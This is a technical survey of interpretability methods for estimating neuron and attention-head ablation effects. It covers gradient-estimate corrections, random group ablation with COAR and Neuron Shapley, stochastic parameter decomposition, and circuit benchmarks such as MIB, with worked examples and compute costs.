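With many prompts for one task, a researcher can learn a separate correction for each unit. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On each of 50 calibration prompts, they patched the 32 heads with the largest estimates. They then averaged each head's errors and added the result to its average estimate over 100 new prompts, where they made no exact measurements. Heads they had never patched kept their original estimates.

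The table shows how this changed the error of the average effects. The last column gives the results for ProbeCal, a variant that estimates errors from curvature.

| Model and task | Correction from exact errors | Correction from curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, IOI | +5% | −33% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual completion | −75% | −46% |
| Qwen3-8B, subject–verb agreement | −19% | −12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | +52% | −8% |
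| Qwen2.5-7B, factual completion | −79% | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, subject–verb agreement | −25% | +1% |

The estimates improved most on factual completion, while the gains on subject–verb agreement were not statistically reliable. The heads' average errors were also most consistent on factual completion. When Zhang and colleagues split the calibration prompts in half, the errors in the two halves had a correlation of about 0.8 on that task and between 0.57 and 0.69 on the others. Using the 1,600 measured effects as the heads' averages, without any gradient estimates, produced 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the estimates.

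Zhang and colleagues attribute the 52% increase to selection bias. They measured a head only on prompts where its estimate was among the largest, and its error on those prompts may differ from its average error. Suppose a head's error is −0.3 on the tenth of prompts where its estimate is large and +0.1 on the rest. Its average error is +0.06, but calibration puts it at −0.3, and subtracting that from the estimates raises the average error to +0.36. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Choosing some calibration measurements at random would avoid the bias, but more of them would be of heads with hardly any effect.

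Calibration also takes time that a researcher could use to verify heads on the new prompts. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for this time after 527 to 2,744 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, verification did better than calibration in every setting.

They also used the calibration errors to decide which heads to verify on each new prompt. This requires knowing only the typical size of a head's error, while a correction also requires knowing its direction. If a head's error is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, no constant correction can help, but the head is worth verifying. With 16 verified heads per prompt and 10,000 prompts, choosing heads this way lowered the error by 12% for Qwen3-8B on IOI, but raised it by 20% for the same model on factual completion and by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI. In the cases where this method or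 the curvature variant was worthwhile with 16 heads, the projected break-even point was between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts.

### Probing curvature instead of measuring errors

ProbeCal replaces the exact calibration measurements with Hessian-vector products. A single product for all heads mixes each head's own curvature with its interactions, which is why it gave a false correction of ½ for M = ab in the earlier example. To separate the two, ProbeCal assigns each head a random sign, computes the product for a joint change with those signs, and multiplies each head's part of the result by that head's sign. This multiplies a head's own curvature by the same sign twice, which leaves it unchanged, but multiplies each interaction by two independent signs, so the interactions average to zero across sign patterns. For M = ab, the correction is +½ for half of the sign patterns and −½ for the others,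 so it averages to the correct value, 0.

The average needs many probes when there are many heads. For the typical head of Qwen3-8B on IOI, the combined interactions were 77 times as large as the head's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues used 400 probes, which reduces the random noise from these interactions by a factor of 20 but would still leave it almost four times as large as the typical head's curvature. The probes also measure curvature only at the starting point, so they miss what happens further along a large change. Each probe took about as long as 15 exact measurements, although the exact measurements ran in batches and the probes ran one at a time.

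In return, the probes cover every head on every calibration prompt, which avoids the selection bias. This may explain why ProbeCal lowered the error on IOI, where corrections from exact measurements raised it. ProbeCal was also better at choosing heads to verify when the budget was large. With 128 verified heads per prompt and 10,000 prompts, it reduced the error by 12% to 35% in all six combinations of model and task.

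### What a corrected score means

For units that a researcher has patched exactly, the score is the ablation effect itself. A shifted estimate for any other unit is signed, in the units of the output metric, and tied to the same replacement, so one run can check it. But it fails the locality test, because the shift comes from other units. Adding neurons to the analysis or drawing a new pilot can change a neuron's score even though its gradient estimate stays the same. If the output does not depend on a neuron at all, its estimate and exact effect are 0, but its corrected score equals the shift.

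Corrections learned across prompts are closer to local, because each head's correction comes from the errors in that head's own estimates. But they describe the head's average effect on similar prompts, so they can be badly wrong for any single prompt.

The confidence intervals in *Prediction-Powered Inference* have a similar limit, since they cover a quantity for a whole population, not individual predictions. A researcher could use this approach to estimate the average effect of the neurons in a layer, correcting the estimate with the mean error from a random sample of neurons. The correction should be a mean because a median would leave out the rare large errors. For a claim about one particular neuron, it is safer to patch that neuron exactly, which takes one forward pass per prompt.

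## Can units be ablated in random groups instead of one at a time?

Exact ablation needs one run per unit, but a run that ablates a random group gives information about all the units. Kramár and colleagues ablated small random groups to check for units their estimates had missed, and they treated interactions between units as a source of error. Other researchers have ablated much larger groups because they want a unit's score to include its interactions with other units.

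### How a group changes the score

In the redundant network M = min(1, a + b), ablating a alone changes nothing. If the researcher also ablates b in half of the runs, ablating a lowers M by 1 in those runs and doesn't change it in the others, so a's average effect is ½. In M = ab, ablating a lowers M only in the runs where b is intact, so its average effect is also ½.

| How often the researcher ablates b | Score of a in M = min(1, a + b) | Score of a in M = ab |
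|---|---|---|
| Never (single ablation) | 0 | 1 |
| In 5% of runs | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| In 50% of runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When units interact only in pairs, a unit's score is

drop from ablating it alone + ablation rate × sum of its interactions with all other units.

At an ablation rate of 5%, the second term is small for a unit with one backup but can be large for a unit that interacts with thousands of others. Redundancy is harder to detect when a unit has more backups. If any one of three units is enough to produce the full output, each scores 0.25 at a rate of 50% but only 0.0025 at 5%, because ablating one changes the output only when the other two are also ablated.

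Ablating units in random groups reduces random measurement error, but it doesn't automatically reduce the number of runs. Each unit has its own unknown score, so working out all the scores takes at least as many runs as there are units, unless most scores are close to zero. Suppose there are 10,000 units whose effects add up perfectly, and 20,000 runs that each ablate a random 5% of them. The random error in each score is then about a twentieth of the error in a single run. Using the same 20,000 runs to ablate each unit twice on its own would only reduce the error to about seven tenths. Grouping could help with neurons like Mishra's, whose effects were smaller than the rounding error. In a real network, though, the effects don't add up perfectly, and the interactions cause variation of their own.

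### Fitting the scores by regression

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For one input, it has three steps:

1. Ablate a random group containing a fixed share of the units, and record the output metric M.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new groups.
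3. Find the constant b and the scores w that minimise the sum, over all runs, of (b + the scores of the units left intact − M)².

A unit's score w estimates how much the metric M drops when the unit is ablated. The score can be positive or negative and is on the same scale as M. In these experiments, M was the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The researchers ablated a unit by setting its weights to zero.

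They tested the scores on new random groups by adding up the scores of the intact units to predict each output, then correlating the predictions with the measured outputs. The table gives the average correlation for new groups the same size as those used for fitting. In the two language models, each unit was a row of a weight matrix for GPT-2 and a block of ten rows for Phi-2.

| Model | Units | Runs per input | Share ablated | Correlation |
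|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 rows | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

In every setup, COAR used more runs than ablating each unit once would have taken. Shah and colleagues found that they could cut the number of runs to between a half and a fifth with little loss of accuracy. For ResNet-50, a fifth of the runs is 20,000, slightly fewer than one per filter. So COAR takes about as much compute as ablating each unit individually, or more, and the reason to use it is that it measures something else.

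On ResNet-50, adding up the exact effects of single ablations predicted the results of ablating 1,136 filters at once with a correlation of only 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR. Single ablation was still the best of the four alternatives to COAR that the researchers tried, which included conductance and a gradient estimate of the single-ablation effects.

This comparison favours COAR in the same way that testing filters one at a time favours activation times gradient over conductance. Single ablation is right by definition for a group of one. Even the smallest groups in the GPT-2 tests contained about 645 rows, so the correlations don't show how well a COAR score predicts the effect of ablating one unit in an otherwise intact network.

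Shah and colleagues provide some evidence on small groups from editing experiments, in which they used the scores to choose which units to remove. Removing eight filters from ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. In another case, removing three filters corrected the label of one image from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Scores learned from networks with many units ablated thus also identified filters that mattered when almost all units were intact. However, the researchers chose how many filters to remove, and these edits test the direction of the effects more than their size.

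The scores also depend on the ablation rate. For ResNet-50, scores fitted at 5% better predicted the effect of ablating small groups, and scores fitted at 10% did better for large ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that a linear model may be too simple and propose trying decision trees or other nonlinear models. Adding a term for each pair of units would separate a unit's own effect from its interactions, and in the toy networks it would recover the single-ablation scores of 0 and 1. But ResNet-50's 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs, and a hundred thousand runs could determine that many terms only if nearly all were zero.

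### Neuron Shapley

Instead of choosing one ablation rate, Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, averaged over all of them. They applied Shapley values to the filters of image classifiers, replacing an ablated filter's output with its mean. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the filters in the set S are intact, and N the total number of filters. The score of filter i is

φᵢ = (1/N) × Σ [V(S with i added) − V(S)] ÷ (number of sets the same size as S),

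where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The division averages the filter's contribution over all sets of one size, and the factor 1/N then averages over the sizes. The result is the same as if one picked an ablation rate at random between 0% and 100%, ablated the other filters at that rate, and measured the effect of filter i.

As is usual with Shapley values, Ghorbani and Zou estimated the scores by sampling:

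1. Put the filters in a random order, remove them one after another, and credit each with the performance lost at its removal.
2. Stop when performance falls below a threshold, and give the remaining filters a credit of zero for this round.
3. After each round, update every filter's average credit and a confidence interval around it.
4. In later rounds, measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest average. When none are left, the top 100 are known with the chosen confidence.

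Step 4 treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing which of many uncertain options to try next. On a small face classifier, this required only 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling. Stopping early gave roughly another tenfold reduction.

The method still takes a lot of compute. Scoring the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Conductance took nearly as long, at 19 hours. Ghorbani and Zou put the total for their method at about 45 million forward passes, but 3,000 rounds of at most 1,500 removals each would come to at most 4.5 million, each on a batch of 128 images. Even 4.5 million passes is about 260 times as many as ablating every filter once on a batch of that size.

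A few filters were critical. Removing the ten with the highest scores lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters made no difference. Removing the top 30 did about as much damage as removing 60 chosen by conductance. For each of four image classes, the researchers also looked for filters that mattered to that class in particular. Removing the filters Neuron Shapley picked hurt performance on that class more than removing those with the largest single-ablation effects.

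Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3. In a random order, about nine filters in ten therefore come up after the network has stopped working, when removing them has no further effect. This is why the early stopping rule works, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret. A filter's Shapley value is roughly a tenth of its average effect in networks missing less than 10% of their filters, because its effect in the other networks is about zero. This shrinks all the scores alike, so it hardly affects the ranking, but the size of a score doesn't predict the effect of any particular ablation.

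Redundancy also lowers Shapley values, because they split credit among interchangeable units. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier with dropout, which tends to make filters less dependent on each other. Its filters' Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing the highest-scoring filters hurt its performance less than it hurt the original's. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

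### What the average leaves out

Ablating units in random groups can reveal the importance of a unit that has a backup, which single ablation can miss. This is useful for someone who plans to remove many units at once, for instance to make a network smaller. However, the scores are less local. As with Shapley values, a unit's score depends on which other units are under study, and in COAR it also depends on the ablation rate.

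The score also describes the unit's role in networks where other units are ablated too. This strengthens the off-distribution objection to ablation, because a unit's measured effect includes changes in later layers caused by the other ablations. Shah and colleagues accept this because COAR is meant to predict the ablated network's output, whatever causes it to change. The objection matters more to a researcher who wants to know what a unit does when the model runs normally. Ablating fewer units at a time keeps the network closer to its normal state but makes redundancy harder to detect.

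COAR scores keep some of the clarity of single-unit ablation. A score of 0.3 means that ablating the unit lowers the metric by about 0.3 on average when a stated fraction of the other units is also ablated. Anyone can test this, but the test takes many runs instead of one.

### Learning what can be ablated

Averaging over random groups can hide a rare combination of units whose ablation does great damage. Parameter decomposition, a related line of work, aims for the stricter standard used in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which must hold for every combination of unimportant parts.

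*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) works with pieces of weight matrices rather than neurons or attention heads. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input, and the method writes each one as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. An earlier method used gradients to estimate which parts of the weights mattered on each input. The researchers dropped this approach because gradient estimates often approximate the real effects poorly.

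Instead, they train a second function alongside the subcomponents. For each input, it predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. A g of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay as it is. A g of 0 means that one should be able to multiply it by anything from 0 to 1, in any combination with the other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the model's output. There are infinitely many such combinations, so training samples them at random:

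multiplier = g + (1 − g) × r, with a new random r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the method to a small language model. Training there minimises a weighted sum of five penalties.

| Penalty | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | How much the output changes under random multipliers |
| Adversarial reconstruction | How much the output changes under multipliers chosen to do the most damage |
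| Minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, for a chosen exponent p |
| Frequency | How often each subcomponent is important across the data |
| Weight difference | How far the subcomponents are from adding up to the original weights |

The 2025 version had no adversarial or frequency penalty, but it had an extra reconstruction penalty that altered one layer at a time. The reconstruction penalties raise g, because protecting every subcomponent keeps the output unchanged, while the minimality penalty lowers it. The function should therefore give a high g only where ablation would do harm.

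In the toy networks, let g apply to the units a and b. For M = ab, reducing either unit lowers the output, so both need a g of 1. For M = min(1, a + b), the output stays the same as long as the two values of g add up to at least 1, so they can be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½. The exponent p determines which of these has the lowest penalty. With p = 0.3, the penalty is 1 when one g is 1 and the other is 0, and 1.62 when both are ½, so training should settle on one unit. With p = 2, setting both to ½ gives the lower penalty, 0.5.

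| | M = min(1, a + b) | M = ab |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Causal importance, p below 1 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Of the three, only causal importance both distinguishes the networks and marks enough units to produce the output. But it isn't well-posed, because either of two interchangeable units can be assigned the 1.

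The standard is stricter than single ablation, which tests only the combinations with exactly one part missing. If a decomposition met the standard, a subcomponent with a g of 0 would have no single-ablation effect. But a subcomponent with no such effect may still have a g of 1, because it may matter only when others are missing. Causal importance also has no sign, and a researcher can't tell from a value of 0.8 how far the output would move.

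### Results in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two on which the earlier gradient-based method hardly worked. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Gemma-2-9B. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

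The number of subcomponents in use seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with between half and four times as many available subcomponents, the number that were ever active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In two competing methods, which replace a layer with a wider and simpler one, the number of active parts grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

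The model's average prediction loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random multipliers on the unimportant subcomponents, and to 2.99 with every subcomponent scaled down to its own g. The original model reached a loss of 2.99 about 9% of the way through its training and 2.84 about 27% of the way through, so the decomposition loses a noticeable part of what the model learned.

The harder test uses an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the multipliers step by step, within the limits set by the importance values, to make the output as different as possible from the original. The divergence between the altered and original predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore ruins the output, so a g of 0 does not yet guarantee that a subcomponent can be safely ablated along with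 others.

Once trained, the importance function scores every subcomponent at every token without further ablations. But it must be trained separately for each model, and every training step includes a search for damaging multipliers. To study one prediction on one prompt, the researchers also optimised a fresh set of importance values. In their first case study this took 2,000 steps, each containing four adversarial steps, or roughly 10,000 forward and backward passes in total. Ablating each active subcomponent once at one token would take about as many runs.

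### When a small set reproduces the output for the wrong reason

Many methods search for a small set of parts that reproduces a behaviour when everything else is ablated. The search can succeed by ablating parts whose effects cancel. Suppose a network's output is M = 1 + a − b, where units a and b both equal 1. Ablating a lowers the output to 0 and ablating b raises it to 2, but ablating both leaves it at 1. A search for the smallest sufficient set would therefore discard both units, although each has a large effect. A network with thousands of parts has many such combinations that an optimiser could find.

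*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example with the prompt "The princess lost", after which the full model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers optimised the importance values to keep as few subcomponents as possible, scaling each of the others down to its importance value, g. The six they kept gave "her" a probability of 0.895, and also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But when an adversary chose which of the discarded subcomponents to ablate and which to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005.

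A search that used random ablations kept 14 subcomponents, but the adversary again pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005. One reason may be that random draws rarely hit a specific harmful combination. If the damage requires ten particular subcomponents to be on or off in a particular pattern, a random draw has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it. When the search included the adversary, it needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443.

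A second case study compares both kinds of test with direct ablation. The model should close an angle bracket after "< u , v", and it gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating a handful of attention subcomponents in the second layer of the intact model cut this to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same subcomponents from a set of 158 that they had found for this prediction. With everything outside the set scaled down to its g, the probability stayed at almost 1, wrongly suggesting that the subcomponents were irrelevant. With an adversary, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 from the intact model.

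The same doubt applies to any circuit found by minimising the loss under one fixed kind of ablation. The doubt is weaker for circuits built from the highest-scoring units, such as the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, because ranking units by score gives errors fewer opportunities to cancel. Those circuits also nearly passed the test of necessity.

An adversary can also be too strict. Parts of a network that play no role on an input still produce small random contributions, and an adversary with enough freedom can combine these to change the answer. The researchers describe a toy case in which demanding complete robustness would rule out a correct explanation. In their evaluation, the adversary must use the same multiplier for a subcomponent on every input in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on any single input. How much robustness to demand is still unsettled, and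 they suggest testing robustness to the ablations people would realistically want to perform.

Failing the adversarial test also doesn't make the six subcomponents spurious, since they match the strongest links in the larger set almost exactly. Four of them carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the next token, and the other two respond to the verb. The six leave out whatever normally suppresses the competing predictions. A single ablation supports this account of the first four, since removing the last subcomponent in the chain from "princess" made the otherwise intact model predict "his".

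## How should a cheap measure be tested and put to use?

Papers that propose a substitute for ablation seldom use the same test, and a method can rank first on one test and last on another. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported correlations with exact effects, Zhang and Wang reported errors on the five most important heads, and most work on circuits reports how much of a behaviour survives.

### What each yardstick can miss

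| Yardstick | What it computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How nearly the estimates and exact effects lie on a straight line | A wrong scale, or the same error added to every unit |
| Mean absolute error | The average size of (estimate − exact effect) over all units | Large errors on a few important units |
| Top-five relative error | The average error on the five units with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects | Errors on all other units, including false positives |
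| Top-ten recall | The share of the ten largest exact effects that are also among the ten largest estimates | The size of the errors |
| Circuit faithfulness | How much of the behaviour remains when only the chosen units are intact | The effect of any single unit |

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons. The exact effect is 1.0 for neuron A, 0.8 for neuron B and 0.01 for each of the other 98. One measure halves every effect, another adds 0.05 to every effect, and a third is exactly right except that it gives B a score of 0.

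| | Halves every effect | Adds 0.05 | Misses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.008 |
| Median relative error | 50% | 500% | 0% |
| Relative error on the top two | 45% | 5% | 40% |
| Recall of the top two | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The measure that misses B has the lowest mean and median errors, but it is the only one that would lead a researcher to overlook the second most important neuron. The measure that adds 0.05 has the highest mean error, although its scores for A and B are nearly right.

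Zhang and colleagues also found, with real corrections, that lowering the mean absolute error did not always improve recall of the ten largest effects. They did not establish that either of the corrections they learned from earlier prompts improved recall for average effects, even where the average error fell by three quarters.

The right test for a measure depends on how its estimates will be used. A researcher who plans to verify 256 neurons by ablation needs the important ones to be in the top 256, but their order within that list hardly matters. Someone who wants to publish a unit's estimated effect without ablating it needs the error for that unit to be small.

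### Faithfulness and the MIB benchmark

Circuit faithfulness compares three values of the output metric m: with the full model N, with only the circuit C intact, and with every unit replaced (∅). The definition is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)).

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model and −3.5 when every activation comes from the contrasting prompt. A circuit that gives 2.1 has a faithfulness of 5.6/7 = 0.8.

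The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, turned this into a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its set-up and a contest built on it. The circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark uses a model for a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. Entrants upload their scores, and the organisers use them to build nine circuits, containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model, and test the circuits on private prompts.

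MIB summarises the nine results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1, the CPR would be 1 and the CMD 0. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 2, the CPR would rise to 2, but the CMD would also rise, to 1, because the circuits would be a worse copy of the model.

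Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The table lists CPR, then CMD, for the three task-model pairs with results from the most methods.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 2.30, not given | 1.21, not given | 0.85, not given |
| One gradient (EAP) | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.08 |
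| Average of four methods | 2.43, 0.03 | 1.88, 0.02 | 1.19, 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with unstable connections removed | 1.89, 0.02 | 1.71, 0.01 | 1.04, 0.08 |

The entry with the best CPR averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which connections to prune. The entry with especially good CMD resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples. But its CMD for multiple choice in Llama was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. The third entry scored whole paths from input to output. On IOI it reached a CPR of 2.24 in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 in Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, and they did not compare how much compute the methods took.

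EAP-IG beat exact patching in two of the three columns, as it had on one task in the tests by Hanna and colleagues. If exact patching can score lower than an approximation on a benchmark, that benchmark does not measure how closely a method matches the exact effects.

CPR and CMD can describe different circuits. On IOI in Qwen, the single gradient had a CPR of 0.26, which means an average faithfulness of about 0.26. The average distance from 1 would then be at least 0.74, but the CMD was 0.15. The two values must therefore come from different circuits built from the same scores, probably because connections are ranked by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

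MIB also provides little evidence about MLP neurons. In MIB, "neuron" means one entry of any hidden vector, and most of the submitted circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

### Later results on the benchmark

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with the published methods in Llama-3.1. Averaged over three runs, RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks (counting easy and hard science questions separately) and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) proposed another scoring method, whose CPR and CMD were comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks.

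The choice of metric can change which method looks best. In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* compared its own method with Matryoshka Attribution, a competitor from the same year. On the paper's tasks, Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for faithfulness of the methods compared but the worst CMD. On MIB, most of its CPR lead came from circuits with a faithfulness above 1.

A measure is hard to test on a real model because nobody knows the right answer. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, avoids this problem by starting from known programs. Software compiles each program into transformer weights, and researchers then train a new transformer to carry out the same computation with weights more like those of an ordinary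 model. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied this procedure to 30 further cases, only 8 passed a check of the result.

MIB includes a test on InterpBench, where the correct circuit is known. A random ranking scored 0.44 and a single gradient scored 0.73. The version of EAP-IG that averages gradients over blended inputs scored 0.71, and the other version scored 0.81. Averaging over blended inputs therefore did not improve on a single gradient in this test, although it greatly raised CPR in the language models.

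### Would the same method find the same units again?

Even if a circuit scores well on one dataset, another sample of prompts may yield a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (datasets of the same size, drawn from the original with replacement) and found a circuit for each. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

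| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which the circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections with an index of 0.56 have 72 in common. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. They also varied with the method's settings. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of the method gave circuits of 3 to 12 connections, and one of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.07 with the median circuit.

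These low figures partly reflect the quality and size of the circuits. The seven IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so none of them described the behaviour well. The Jaccard index also drops sharply when tiny circuits differ even slightly. Two six-connection circuits that differ in only one connection have an index of 0.71. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which is reasonable for circuits with hundreds of connections, but a six-connection circuit would fall below it after a single substitution.

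Researchers have taken up the problem. In 2026, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, added a special track on reproducibility and reliability.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* looked at individual prompts instead of resampled datasets. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it took the highest-scoring 10% of units according to EAP-IG or RelP. The units that appeared for at least half of the prompts formed the task's circuit. The study covered six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and it asked three questions:

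- Consistency: how much of a single prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit?
- Necessity: does setting the task's circuit to zero lower accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same number and types of units?
- Specificity: does it harm the task more than zeroing the circuits of other tasks does?

Each cell below gives the result for EAP-IG, then for RelP.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
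|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Specificity (extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points) | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts, mostly because all the tasks depend on the same parts. Of the 17 parts common to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were much more specific to each task, and zeroing them usually lowered accuracy far more than zeroing random neurons. The exception was IOI, where zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

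A consistency of 4% is well above chance. If the selections were random, practically no neuron would appear in the top 10% for half of the prompts, but roughly 1,000 of each prompt's neurons did, and removing them caused the damage. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so each prompt's top 10% contains at least 22,900, most of which probably have negligible effects and an arbitrary rank. The result is therefore evidence against describing a task by a long list of neurons, but weaker evidence against using a short list of neurons that recur.

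EAP-IG and RelP often disagreed. Their scores for heads and MLP blocks on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, or 0.16 for neurons. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks were more alike, with an index of 0.56. A circuit from one of these methods may therefore reflect the method more than the task, which is a good reason to use exact ablation on the units a claim depends on.

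### A working procedure

The following procedure combines these checks with the corrections that have worked for single units.

1. **Fix the question.** Choose the prompts, the replacement value and the output metric before looking at any scores, and set half of the prompts aside. Run the model in float32 and use a sham perturbation to find the smallest effect it can resolve.
2. **Screen.** Run attribution patching for every neuron, reading activations after the activation function. Keep the signed score for each prompt. Patch a few dozen random units exactly to check that the estimates work in this model at all.
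3. **Flag.** Mark the estimates that are likely to be wrong.
4. **Correct.** If the errors in a random pilot mostly have the same sign, shift the unmeasured estimates by their median. If the signs are mixed, leave the estimates alone.
5. **Verify.** Patch the highest-ranked and flagged units exactly, and use those results in place of the estimates.
6. **Test the remainder.** Patch a random sample of the units that were neither flagged nor highly ranked.
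7. **Repeat.** Score the same units on the prompts set aside, and compare the two sets of scores.
8. **Move to groups if necessary.** If the scores do not reproduce, ablate fixed groups of neurons and make claims only about the groups.

For attention heads, Zhang and Wang's reliability score can flag bad estimates. In Pythia-410M, a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. Without the quarter of units that have the smallest effects, where a mistake matters least, the figure was above 97% in every model they tested.

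Zhang and Wang also prove a limit on the error left after correcting every flagged unit for curvature. With a threshold of 0.1, the error in the summed effects is at most 10% of the combined size of the unflagged estimates, plus the remainder that a curvature correction leaves. Their estimated bound on that remainder is useful but can fail, since it held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

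For single neurons, exact patching takes less compute than the reliability score, so flagging makes sense only with a rough score that covers many neurons at once.

For a claim about one prompt, a researcher should verify the units ranked highest for that prompt. For a claim about the average effect over a dataset, the researcher should measure the same units' effects exactly on every prompt, or on a random sample of prompts to avoid selection bias.

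If the scores are local, a researcher can store them and repeat the analysis by averaging over 100 bootstrap samples, without running the model again. A claim about a set of units acting together needs a test that ablates them together. Comparing the effect with that of ablating a random set of the same size, and with that of ablating another task's circuit, shows whether it is specific to those units and that task.

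### What the procedure takes for 250,880 neurons

A researcher might want one score for each neuron on each of 100 prompts in a model the size of Mishra's, which has 28 layers of 8,960 neurons each.

| Step | Passes for 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Exact ablation of every neuron | 25,088,000 |
| Screening, three passes per prompt | 300 |
| Verifying 256 neurons per prompt | 25,600 |
| Testing 64 random others per prompt | 6,400 |
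| Repeating all three steps on 100 new prompts | 32,300 |

Screening and verification together take 25,900 passes, about 970 times fewer than exact ablation of every neuron. The random test and the repeat bring the total to 64,600, about 390 times fewer than exact ablation.

At 200 passes per second, within the range Zhang and colleagues achieved on the larger Gemma-2-9B, the whole procedure would take about five and a half minutes, while exact ablation of every neuron would take 35 hours. For one task in a small model, a researcher could simply do the exact runs. Testing each neuron separately at each of 100 tokens would take 145 days, which makes the shortcut necessary.

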